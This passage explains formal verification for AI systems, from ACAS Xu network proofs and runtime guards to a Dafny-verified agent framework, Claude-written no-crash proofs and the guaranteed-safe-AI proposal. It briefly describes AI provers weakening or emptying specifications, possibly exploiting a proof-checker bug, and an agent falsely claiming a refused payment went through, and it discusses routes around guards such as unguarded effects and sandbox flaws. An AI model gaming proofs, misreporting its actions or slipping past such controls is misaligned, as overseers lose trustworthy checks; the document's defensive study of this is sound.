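| Intruder slightly to the right | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Intruder slightly to the left | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 6 |

"Clear of conflict" is not the best choice in either position, so the network satisfies property 3 in both. But "clear of conflict" has the best average, so the system would advise the drone to fly straight on. A stronger property, that one particular turn beats "clear of conflict" in every possible position, would prevent this, because that turn would also have the better weighted average. Unlike property 3, property 1 also holds for the average if all the possible positions meet its conditions, because an average of scores below 1,500 is also below 1,500.

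The system also adjusts the network's output scores, for example to avoid ending a strong turn too early. Julian and colleagues found that these adjustments initially had less effect with their networks than with the table. This led to extra reversals of direction, which a proof about the network alone would not have revealed.

Another approach is to prove that small errors in the inputs cannot change the advice. Katz and colleagues tried this at five arbitrary points in one network. An error of up to 0.025 in each input, on the scale the network uses, could not change the advice at any of the five points, but an error of 0.05 could at two of them. They could prove a similar property for all inputs at once only for smaller networks.

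### A whole encounter

None of the ten properties states that the aircraft will miss each other. Each concerns a single piece of advice, but the network gives new advice every second during an encounter. A network could alternate every second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn. It would never advise "clear of conflict", so it would satisfy property 3 throughout, but the drone would fly almost straight towards the intruder.

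To rule this out, a verifier has to combine the network with a model of how both aircraft move. Bak and Tran did this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). They worked backwards from collisions to check whether a drone following the networks' advice could have reached them from a safe starting position. They found encounters that ended in a collision, even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies in a straight line.

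The result shows that a list of sensible properties can leave out the main purpose of a system. It is consistent with the earlier proofs, because the networks can satisfy those properties and still lead a drone into a collision. The simulations suggest that such collisions are rare. Earlier researchers, working on a version of the system that still used a table, looked directly for regions where collisions cannot occur. Katz and colleagues describe that method and suggest combining it with their own.

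### Runtime guards

If engineers cannot prove enough about a network, they can add something simpler that can override it. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller that nobody has proved safe normally runs the system, while a simple, verified controller stands by. A monitor, also verified, switches to the simple controller before the complex one can do any damage.

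The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still prevent a collision. Suppose the complex controller drives a car and the simple one only brakes. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, stopping takes 40 metres. But the monitor checks only ten times a second, and between checks the complex controller might accelerate by 3 metres per second every second. The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller when an obstacle is still about 43 metres away. The car will then stop in time whatever the complex controller does, so the engineers need to prove things only about the brakes and the monitor.

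Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favour guards of this kind for AI components. Testing is more useful when a guard is simple enough to understand. Littlewood and Strigini showed that a failure-free test, on its own, gives only an even chance that a component will run for as long again without failing. If engineers are already 95% confident that the component has no faults, Bloomfield and Rushby say that they can expect it to run without failing for about ten times as long as the test. The few copies of a new aircraft system in service in its first year might need to run for 100,000 hours in total, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. Each year's experience then supports confidence in the next year. This reasoning may not apply to a neural network, because nobody has good grounds for the initial 95% confidence.

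A guard relies on accurate observations. The monitor in the car needs the distance to the obstacle, and if it gets that from the same neural network that steers the car, one error can make both fail. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, notes that monitors are limited because they lack access to the true situation while the system is running. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many guards for self-driving cars will need machine learning to perceive the road, and suggest guarding those guards with even simpler ones. ACAS Xu is an easier case because its inputs are already a few numbers, such as distances and speeds.

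### Keeping part of the table

For ACAS Xu, the obvious fallback is the table that the networks replaced. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) proposes a design that uses it this way. Before the system flies, engineers divide the possible situations into small boxes. For each box, a verifier tries to prove that the network gives only advice that the table also gives there. The system uses the network in the boxes where the proof succeeds and keeps the table for the rest. In flight, a simple component looks up which box the aircraft is in and selects the network or the table accordingly.

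Unlike in the usual Simplex design, the monitor doesn't need to detect that something is going wrong, because the engineers have decided beforehand where they trust the network. The table specifies the right advice in every situation, so they also don't have to think of ten properties and hope that these are enough.

The design saves memory only if most of the proofs succeed. The networks need 2.4 megabytes and the whole table needs 2,400, so to fit into 120 megabytes the system can keep no more than about 5% of the table. To save more memory, an engineer can retrain the networks where they disagree with the table, or use smaller boxes so that the system stores less of the table for each failed proof.

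The hybrid is guaranteed to behave like the table, including any mistakes it contains. A perfect copy would have just as many near-collisions as the table. Sensor error and rounding need separate treatment here too. The hybrid removes the danger that the network adds new faults in situations nobody tested.

### What aviation regulators accept

In 2018, Julian and colleagues called the use of neural networks in certified, safety-critical aircraft systems unprecedented. In the usual approval process, engineers trace each piece of software to a requirement. This works badly for neural networks because the individual parameters of a trained network have no separate purposes.

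In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The ACAS Xu networks are learned AI, which is easier to approve because the version that engineers verify is the version that flies. The FAA favours introducing AI gradually, starting where failures would do less harm. The roadmap does not specify what evidence a manufacturer would need for a collision-avoidance network.

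Its European counterpart, EASA, has published more detailed guidance. In a 2024 concept paper on AI that assists people or works alongside them, EASA asks for "learning assurance", a controlled process for choosing data, training a model and verifying it. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in aviation. Industry groups are also working on common standards. *Science of Safe AI* lists a shared set of definitions from two of them, EUROCAE and SAE.

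A 2023 report by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace also studied mathematical proofs as evidence. Its example was a network that estimates how long an aircraft part will last before it needs replacing. Collins contributed networks of this type to the verification contest, along with properties to check, such as a limit on how far the estimate can move when the sensor readings change slightly. Seven verifiers settled all 62 of these problems in 2026. Such a network can help schedule maintenance on the ground, where an engineer can still inspect the part before deciding what to do.

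## Machine-checked proofs for the software around a model

Large language models are too big for the verifiers that solved the ACAS Xu problems, and nobody can state mathematically what such a model must never write. But a model only produces text. When people use it as an agent for tasks such as answering email or paying bills, ordinary software called an agent framework reads the text and performs the actions it specifies. Developers can prove properties of the framework even though they can prove very little about the model.

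In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved that a small agent framework performs only permitted actions, whatever the model requests. Later that year, Anthropic and the company Theorem proved that parts of 123 software libraries will not crash on any input below a certain size. Those libraries are not specific to AI, but the same methods could remove some of the assumptions behind Moon and Varshney's proof.

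### A model that might request anything

Moon and Varshney base their idea on fail-safes in other industries. In a nuclear reactor, gravity drops the control rods if the operators lose active control, whatever the cause. Similarly, an agent framework should refuse a forbidden action whether the model's request results from a misunderstanding, an attacker's trick or the model's own scheming. The framework acts as a runtime guard, like the monitor that brakes a car, but its task is easier because it receives requests as data in a fixed format instead of camera images that it must interpret. The designer lists the kinds of action that an agent can take, such as "read this file" or "pay this amount", and the framework accepts nothing else.

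The proof is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that the verifier relies on SMT solvers, programs that settle many logical and arithmetical questions automatically, although programmers often have to supply hints. The Dafny code represents the model as an empty procedure and specifies only the format of its output, so the proof has to work for every possible action in that format. Specialists call this assumption "havoc". A proof that succeeds under it holds whether the model is well-behaved, hijacked or replaced by a random number generator.

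### A payment limit, step by step

Moon and Varshney's method, called refinement, compares a simple description of what is allowed, such as "an agent may spend $100 in total", with the more complicated program that does the work.

The description has one variable, *T*, the number of dollars spent so far, which starts at 0. When the model requests a payment of *a* dollars, the payment can go through and add *a* to *T* only if *a* is positive and *T* + *a* is at most 100. If the payment doesn't go through, nothing happens.

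The program instead stores the remaining budget, *R*, in cents, starting at 10,000. When the model requests a payment of *a* dollars, the program checks that *a* is positive and that 100*a* is at most *R*. If so, it sends the payment and subtracts 100*a* from *R*. Otherwise, it rejects the request.

The proof connects the two with the equation *R* = 10,000 − 100*T*, and has four steps:

1. The description is safe. *T* starts at 0 and no permitted payment takes it above 100, so it stays at or below 100 after any number of requests.
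2. The two match at the start, because *R* is 10,000 when *T* is 0.
3. If they match before a request, they match after it. When the program pays, 100*a* is at most *R*, which equals 10,000 − 100*T*. Dividing by 100 shows that *T* + *a* is at most 100, so the description permits the same payment. The new values, *R* − 100*a* and *T* + *a*, still satisfy the equation. When the program refuses, neither number changes.
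4. Every run of the program therefore corresponds to a run of the description with the same payments. The description never allows more than $100 in total, so the program never pays more than that.

| Request | The program's check | *T* afterwards | *R* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $60 | 6,000 is within 10,000, so it pays | 60 | 4,000 |
| Pay $50 | 5,000 exceeds 4,000, so it refuses | 60 | 4,000 |
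| Pay $40 | 4,000 is within 4,000, so it pays | 100 | 0 |

Suppose the programmer forgot to check that *a* is positive. A model could request a payment of −$1,000. The program would subtract −100,000 cents, raising the remaining budget to 110,000 cents, and the model could then spend $1,100 even if the bank ignored the negative payment. A tester who tried only sensible amounts would miss this error, but the verifier would catch it at step 3 because the description does not permit negative payments.

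### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal framework in which a developer lays out an agent's work as a graph and the result of each step determines the next step. The version they verified offers four kinds of action. Under its policy, the agent may read files only inside its workspace folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps.

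Dafny verified the code and then translated it into Python. When the researchers ran the Python version on a mix of permitted and forbidden requests, it recorded only permitted actions.

Such proofs have traditionally taken a lot of expert work. The correctness proof for the CompCert compiler is eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to the Dafny paper. Moon and Varshney instead had Claude models write the specification, the mathematical model of the framework and the proof. They ran this process four times on two example agents, using between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens each time, and every proof eventually succeeded. The Dafny verifier took at most 2.5 seconds to check the finished proof for one path through an agent.

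Moon and Varshney acknowledge that PocketFlow was an easy target. Popular frameworks such as LangChain are much larger, and the researchers regard interfaces with dozens of kinds of action as the real engineering test.

### Checking for empty specifications

If an AI writes both the specification and the proof, it can make the proof easy by choosing a specification that every program satisfies, such as "The program pays whenever it decides to pay". Moon and Varshney therefore use an "information barrier". The AI that writes the safety property sees the format of the actions and a template for the property, but not the framework's code, so it can't just describe what the code already does. Later stages cannot weaken the property.

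Each specification then has to pass three tests. First, Dafny must be able to parse it. Second, software removes the substance of the proof and runs the verifier again. If the verifier still accepts the result, the specification fails because it imposes no real requirement. Third, a language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof, and the verifier must reject the altered proof.

A rule that restricted nothing passed all three tests. One of the example agents searched documents before answering, and the template had no field for recording what that agent did. With the barrier in place, the AI used a similar field as a stand-in, so the rule about that field still had something to restrict. In comparison runs without the barrier, the AI recognised the mismatch and left the field blank, so the rule was true only because the field was always empty.

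In the payment example, the equivalent mistake would be proving that "total card spending" never exceeds $100 when the program never records any card spending. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every field mentioned in a rule can contain something.

### Effects outside the interface

The guarantee applies only if every effect passes through the verified interface, a condition that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. If the payment agent can also control a web browser with a saved credit card, it can buy things without making a payment request. Bugs in Python or the operating system may also let effects bypass the interface.

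Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. But sandboxes depend on software that has its own faults. The researchers cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system that let programs gain extra privileges and had existed for nearly a decade.

The mathematical model also leaves out simultaneous operations. If two copies of the payment program share one budget and both read *R* = 10,000 at the same moment, each can approve $100, and the agent can spend $200. The four-step proof does not rule this out, because it assumes the program finishes one request before starting the next.

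The guarantee is much weaker if the list includes a broad action such as "run any command on this computer", as many coding agents require. The framework can allow or forbid that action, but has little control over what happens once it is allowed. Even PocketFlow's narrow rules can allow harm, because they restrict which tools the agent uses but not how it uses them. For example, an agent with an approved email tool could send a workspace file to the wrong person. The method can handle rules about the details of an action, so a stricter policy could list permitted recipients.

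The framework cannot enforce rules about truthfulness, because it would have to understand what the agent says. If the framework refuses a payment, the agent can still tell its user that it has paid the bill. Moon and Varshney leave such problems to safety training and other methods that work on the model.

They argue that their guarantee, unlike those methods, does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, which covers every possible request, but less clearly true of the whole system, because a more capable model is more likely to find an unguarded route if one exists.

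### Proofs that libraries will not crash

Developers can close some of those routes by proving more about the code a framework depends on. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a large effort to do this in partnership with Theorem, which specialises in formal methods.

The 123 libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs to find any that make it fail. Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes the input to one part of a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic expressed the expected results of 239 of these tests as mathematical properties, and Claude wrote the proofs. Each proof shows that the program exits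 normally for every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

A proof can cover so many inputs because it is based on the code's structure rather than on running the code. For example, a program might copy a name from a file into a space with room for 256 bytes. The file begins with the name's length, *n*, and the program rejects the file if *n* is more than 256. Otherwise, it copies *n* bytes, one at a time.

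Let *i* be the number of bytes copied so far. It starts at 0, so *i* ≤ *n* ≤ 256. The program copies another byte only if *i* is less than *n*, so the byte lands inside the space and *i* rises to no more than *n*. The statement *i* ≤ *n* ≤ 256 therefore stays true throughout, so the program never writes outside the space, whatever the file contains. Without the check on *n*, the argument would fail, and the failure would reveal the bug.

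Claude found and patched bugs that had gone unnoticed in the libraries for years. Some of the proofs therefore apply to the corrected code, and anyone still using an old version does not get the guarantee. Anthropic has published proofs for the programs that needed no changes, along with specifications for programs that Claude could not prove correct. The 239 proofs are only the successful attempts, so they don't show how likely the method is to work on another library.

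### The size and cost of the proofs

Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, puts the total at 180 million lines. That is about 750,000 lines per entry point, and nearly 14 times the length of the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude wrote the same year. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, estimates that Claude wrote a billion lines for the project.

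Nobody has to read the proofs, because they are written for Rocq, a system whose small central program, the kernel, checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs an ideal task for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

The work took a few weeks, whereas Anthropic says formal verification has historically required years of expert effort. But the older projects often proved much more. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. Its proof establishes that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input, while Anthropic's proofs establish only that a program will not crash or fail its own checks.

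The guarantee also applies only to a modelled computer. The proofs assume that the program does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory and runs on a RISC-V processor. Most people use these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with different supporting software. They benefit from any bugs Claude fixed in the original code, but the proofs do not cover the machine code their computers run.

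*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much harder x86 code is to verify than RISC-V code. The RISC-V version of a common routine for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions, including four jumps. The x86 version, which is optimised for speed, has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps.

Leip's team at the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 has proved a property of a complete x86 program running under Linux, from launch to exit. The proof assumes one model of processor and no outside interference. It also allows the program to crash during startup, before it reaches its main task. That might be acceptable for a payment framework, since a program that crashes at that stage has not paid anyone, but it would not be acceptable for a flight-control program.

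### AlphaProof Code and Signal

Google DeepMind has proved more ambitious properties of a narrower piece of software. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that a team of AI agents called AlphaProof Code verified the core cryptographic protections in the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. The agents wrote more than three million lines of proof in Lean, a system similar to Rocq.

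These properties concern security as well as crashes. A program can run without crashing and still fail to protect messages if a programmer implemented a sound design incorrectly. To rule this out, the agents had to connect individual machine instructions to the guarantees the protocol's designers intended.

The proof covers only two-person conversations in a small program built around Signal's code library. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof does not cover the whole library, and reports that about 6.5 million lines were generated.

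### Shrinking the trusted base

Moon and Varshney have to trust the compiler that turns their verified Dafny code into Python, as well as Python itself, the operating system and the code that converts the model's text into a request. A fault in any of these could make the running software violate the properties they proved.

Such faults are common enough to worry about. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes tests of a file-compression program whose correctness had been proved in Lean. The bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that runs alongside the verified program, and it allowed data to overflow the space set aside for it. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, December 2026) reported that AI had found faults in the compiler for the Rust programming language and in eBPF, a part of Linux.

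Proofs about machine code remove the compiler from the trusted base because they apply to the instructions it produces. Suppose a faulty compiler translates the payment program so that it keeps only the last 32 binary digits of 100*a*. For a payment of $42,949,673, the true value is 4,294,967,300 cents, but the program computes 4, which is within the budget, and approves the payment. A proof about the original code would not reveal this error, but an attempt to prove the machine code correct would fail at the faulty instruction.

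Combining the two methods would mean proving the payment limit for the compiled framework:

| What must be right | Proof in Dafny | Proof about machine code |
|---|---|---|
| The payment policy | Trusted | Trusted |
| The compiler and the language's runtime | Trusted | Covered by the proof |
| The code that turns text into requests | Trusted | Can be covered |
| The operating system and processor | Trusted | Trusted to match a mathematical model |
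| The proof checker | Dafny's verifier and its solver | A small kernel |
| No other way to pay from outside the program | Trusted | Trusted |

A machine-code proof could also help with effect exclusivity. Leip's proof covers everything the program does, including what it writes to its output. A similar proof might show that a framework contacts the bank only through the verified payment code. It could not rule out the agent having another route, such as a browser running as a separate program.

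The proofs still depend on large assumptions. Keles notes that the models of the processor and of Linux need checking, because a proof about a computer that behaves differently from the real one may be worthless. Proof checkers can also have bugs. Keles reports that people now discuss whether a language model might have exploited an error in Lean's kernel, although Kleppmann thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker. A model that tries millions of proofs and keeps whatever the checker accepts would have many chances to hit such an error. Checking the same proof with a second, separately written checker would reduce this risk, unless both have the same bug.

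No proof of this kind yields a failure rate. Failures of the kind covered cannot happen if the trusted base is sound, but if it is unsound, they may happen every time somebody makes a request that triggers the flaw. Engineers can, however, estimate how often random hardware errors occur. For example, if the payment program has spent its whole budget, *R* is 0. A stray particle that flips the binary digit worth 2²⁰ would then change *R* to 1,048,576 cents, letting the agent spend another $10,485. Moon and Varshney exclude hardware faults from their guarantee, as the proof of seL4 does. Protecting against these faults requires error-correcting memory or a second copy of the number, rather than a more detailed proof of the software.

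### Whether the model matches the code

Tolmach and Klaus argue that now that AI can write proofs easily, the hard part is choosing what to prove and describing the program correctly. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with these tasks, but they also cite several academic studies to support their argument.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude to translate the company's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, into mathematical form. This led to 16 sets of bug fixes, including fixes for bugs that appear when operations overlap. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real. But Claude wrote the mathematical version by reading the code, and could have left out an error or made a false assumption about how the parts interact. Proofs about that version would not reveal such a mismatch with the code.

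In one study, researchers asked Claude for a mathematical model of a database program. Claude returned essentially a textbook version of the method the program uses. It passed every automatic check but had little to do with the program itself. Across leading AI models, such descriptions were almost always grammatically correct but scored only about 46% for matching the real code.

Moon and Varshney partly avoid this problem by running Python translated from the verified Dafny code. The proof would be much less useful to someone who kept running the original PocketFlow, because an AI wrote the mathematical version of it. The proofs by Anthropic and Google DeepMind avoid the problem more completely because they start from the actual machine instructions.

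Tolmach and Klaus recommend using fixed rules, where possible, to translate code into mathematics. If a rule is wrong, engineers can correct it once and fix the translation of every program it affects. An easier check is to run the mathematical version and the real program on the same random inputs and compare the results. This can expose errors in the translation but cannot prove that there are none.

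### Whether the specification matches the intention

Even a perfect model of the code does not help if the property being proved is wrong. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI translating into Lean the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The correct answer is 45, because 3² × 5 = 45.) The AI declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any statement follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the false claim.

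In another study, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of its statements as well formed, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. A second AI can check the statements, but it won't catch every error. In a study of software specifications, AI judges missed about a quarter of the faulty ones. The problem may get worse when developers reward an AI for completing proofs, because weakening the statement is often easier than finding the bug.

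Mathematicians have an advantage over people verifying software, which rarely comes with an agreed statement to prove. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem was settled long before Claude proved it, and Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that Claude had proved the standard version.

The no-crash proofs avoid this by using existing tests and a property that hardly anyone would dispute. But "does not crash" leaves out most of what people want from software. An image library that turned every photograph black could satisfy it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about such mistakes, where software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. They rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect, and a no-crash proof doesn't rule them out either.

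Keles wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and to state which properties of which program someone has proved. Even CompCert and seL4, which experts had reviewed at length, turned out to have bugs. Keles also points out that a bug report is much easier to check than a claim of correctness, because anyone can try the failing input it gives. A proof covers every input, but a single mistake in its definitions can make it meaningless. AI is now producing far more proofs than experts can review.

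The proofs are still useful. Most software gets much less checking than aircraft software, as the long-hidden bugs in the 123 libraries show, so removing coding errors is a substantial gain. The proofs also leave reviewers with much less to read, because a payment policy may fit on one line while the program that enforces it may run to thousands.

Even a one-line rule can be hard to get right. In the example, it is unclear whether bank fees count toward the $100 limit, or whether a $60 refund lets the agent spend that money again. If the agent worked in several currencies, somebody would also have to choose a source for the exchange rate. A verifier can prove that the program follows any of these rules, but the company has to decide which one it wants.

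## The proposal for guaranteed safe AI and its critics

The proof of a payment limit covers what a program does, but not the consequences in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof to those consequences by having developers of safety-critical AI calculate an upper limit on the probability that it causes harm. The paper's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex.

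Proponents of guaranteed safe AI argue that testing alone can't establish an upper limit on the probability of failure, because testers may miss serious failures and users may behave differently from testers. They cite civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. After engineers understood the theory better, the collapse rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

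### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier calculates whether the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

Without a world model, a verifier can prove only statements about an AI's outputs, such as most of the ACAS Xu properties, and not whether two aircraft will collide.

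For each situation and action, the model gives a set of possible probabilities for what happens next, because designers often don't know the exact values. If they know only that the chance of a storm is between 1% and 3%, the model includes that whole range, and a cautious verifier uses whichever value makes harm most likely. If *m* is the set of probability models that the designers consider possible, *π* is the AI's way of choosing actions and *δ* is the highest acceptable risk, one form of the guarantee is

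$$\max_{p\in m} P_p(\text{harm}\mid\pi)\le\delta$$

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the property holds in every possible world |
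| Specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no numerical guarantee | 4: automated tests that adapt to the AI's responses | 10: a proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier may still be searching for failures, but it can calculate how much of the search remains. At level 9, it has proved an upper limit on the chance of failure, though the proof may be too long for anyone to read.

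A designer can mix levels of precision, for example by modeling a machine's sensors precisely and the people around it more loosely. The AI can remain a black box, since the guarantee may come from checking each output before it takes effect.

### A guarantee for a small power grid

Dalrymple and colleagues list power grids among the infrastructure that their approach could protect. An invented example illustrates the approach. A small island's grid should run at 50 hertz (cycles per second), and the specification requires the frequency to stay within 0.5 hertz of that. The frequency falls when customers use more power than the generators supply, and rises when they use less. An AI controls a battery that can add or absorb up to 20 megawatts.

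Let *x* be the current deviation from 50 hertz, *u* the battery's output in megawatts, and *d* the surplus or shortfall from the rest of the grid. In the world model, the deviation one second later is

$$x'=x+0.01(u+d),\qquad -10\le d\le 10$$

A guard accepts the AI's command only if *x* + 0.01*u* is between −0.4 and 0.4. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest command that meets this condition. The unpredictable *d* can then move the frequency by at most 0.1 hertz, so *x*′ stays between −0.5 and 0.5. A suitable command always exists, because even at a deviation of 0.5 the battery can absorb 10 megawatts, which brings *x* + 0.01*u* down to 0.4. So if the grid starts within its limits, it stays within them whatever the AI commands.

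The model allows any value of *d* in the range instead of predicting what customers will do, and the proof covers every value. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way because nobody can build a model of people that is both accurate and intelligible.

The guard can also handle sensor error. If the frequency reading can be wrong by 0.05 hertz, the guard can tighten its limit from 0.4 to 0.35 hertz. In the worst case, the battery then needs its full 20 megawatts.

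But the model has a serious flaw, because it assumes that the battery never runs out. If the grid is short by 10 megawatts for five hours, the battery has to supply 50 megawatt-hours. Once a real battery is empty, the guard's commands do nothing and the frequency falls by 0.1 hertz every second. The frequency then leaves the permitted range within ten seconds, even though the proof contains no mistake.

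No controller can fix this with a finite battery. The engineers would have to give the system other generators or the ability to disconnect customers. They would then also have to change the specification, since a controller could otherwise keep the frequency perfect by cutting off a hospital.

A realistic model would have to include much more:

| Part of the grid | What to model | How well engineers can know it |
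|---|---|---|
| Generators and batteries | Output limits, response times, stored energy | Well, from physics and measurement |
| Power lines | Capacity, and which lines overload when another fails | Well, if records are up to date |
| Sensors and communications | Errors, delays and lost messages | Fairly well in normal operation |
| Weather | Wind and solar output, storm damage | As probabilities, which are rougher for extremes |
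| Customers and operators | Demand, decisions and mistakes | As a range of possible behaviour |
| Attackers | Which equipment they could take over | Poorly |

### How much the model limits the guarantee

If a power station supplying 80 megawatts fails, the frequency could fall by 0.8 hertz in a second. The proof does not apply then, because *d* is far outside its assumed range. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* in each step, a system proved safe in the model stays safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

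If there is one step per second and *ε* is one in a million, the chance of failure could be as high as 0.36% per hour. To meet aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour, the model could be wrong only about once in 114,000 years.

Engineers would need evidence for such a figure, and ten years of records would give them about 87,660 hours. If *d* stayed within its range throughout, the 3/*n* rule would support a limit of about one failure in 29,000 hours, which is roughly 34,000 times looser than aviation's limit. Even that limit assumes that the next decade will resemble the last. A better proof would not tighten it, because all the remaining uncertainty is in the model.

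Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend watching for signs that the model is wrong and switching to a trusted backup. On the island, a sudden shortfall of more than 10 megawatts could trigger automatic disconnection of some customers. They also suggest approving an AI for a limited period and verifying it again before renewing approval. Each proof then has to cover less time, but the total risk over a year falls only if engineers use what they learn to improve the model.

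### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a programme to develop these ideas. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million. It began in 2024, with Dalrymple as its first director, and should finish at the end of 2027.

The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that would check other AI systems' decisions against mathematical models. Teams would try it on energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning.

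In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each leading model of the previous year had exceeded expectations, so many of the abilities the programme needed would probably arrive without its help. ARIA moved the money into tools for writing and checking proofs.

ARIA later also dropped the planned second round of physical applications. ARIA says it wanted the programme to show a safer way of deploying powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That depended partly on high-risk AI not becoming openly available, a hope that ARIA concluded had failed. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the programme's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann now wants the programme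 to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

This narrower aim has a precedent. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified software on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Dalrymple suggested that a first demonstration could be a verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of the power, water and air traffic control systems.

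By December 2026, ARIA was accepting proposals from teams that would use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The selected teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each finished system. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of an earlier cybersecurity competition.

ARIA highlights one of the earlier projects, on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how medicines move through it. They are now developing tools with companies. This is useful groundwork, but it does not yet demonstrate that an AI can run a supply chain with a guaranteed limit on harm.

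ARIA's decision to drop the physical applications did not follow a failed test of the full method, but it means the programme will produce less evidence about the hardest part of the proposal, modelling the physical world. Ammann still hopes to reach energy and transport later. Ammann thinks an ordinary proof of stability may be unattainable for a neural network controlling a power grid, and favours "neural certificates". One kind assigns a number to every state of the grid, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number always falls until the grid reaches its normal state, the grid is stable. A neural network can search for a suitable formula for the number, and a smaller trusted program can check it.

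### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and that no one can describe the physical world in symbols accurately enough for strong guarantees. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This ruled out failures from certain bugs but did not prove that the rover would land safely. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

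The difficulty is greater with living things. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, which was close to the limit of what was possible. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require a far larger simulation and detailed measurements of the person's body as a starting point.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave three replies. A model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee appropriately. An AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that models can be accurate enough. And every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit.

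The reply about uncertainty works for uncertainty that the designers know about. They can widen the range of *d*, but doing so would not have revealed that the battery could run out. The reply about dangerous plans is weaker. An attacker's plan can succeed if a few predictions are right, and the attacker can adjust it along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover every way harm could occur. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that people cannot inspect. The point about explicit assumptions is sound, but it is a better reason to write models down than to trust the resulting number.

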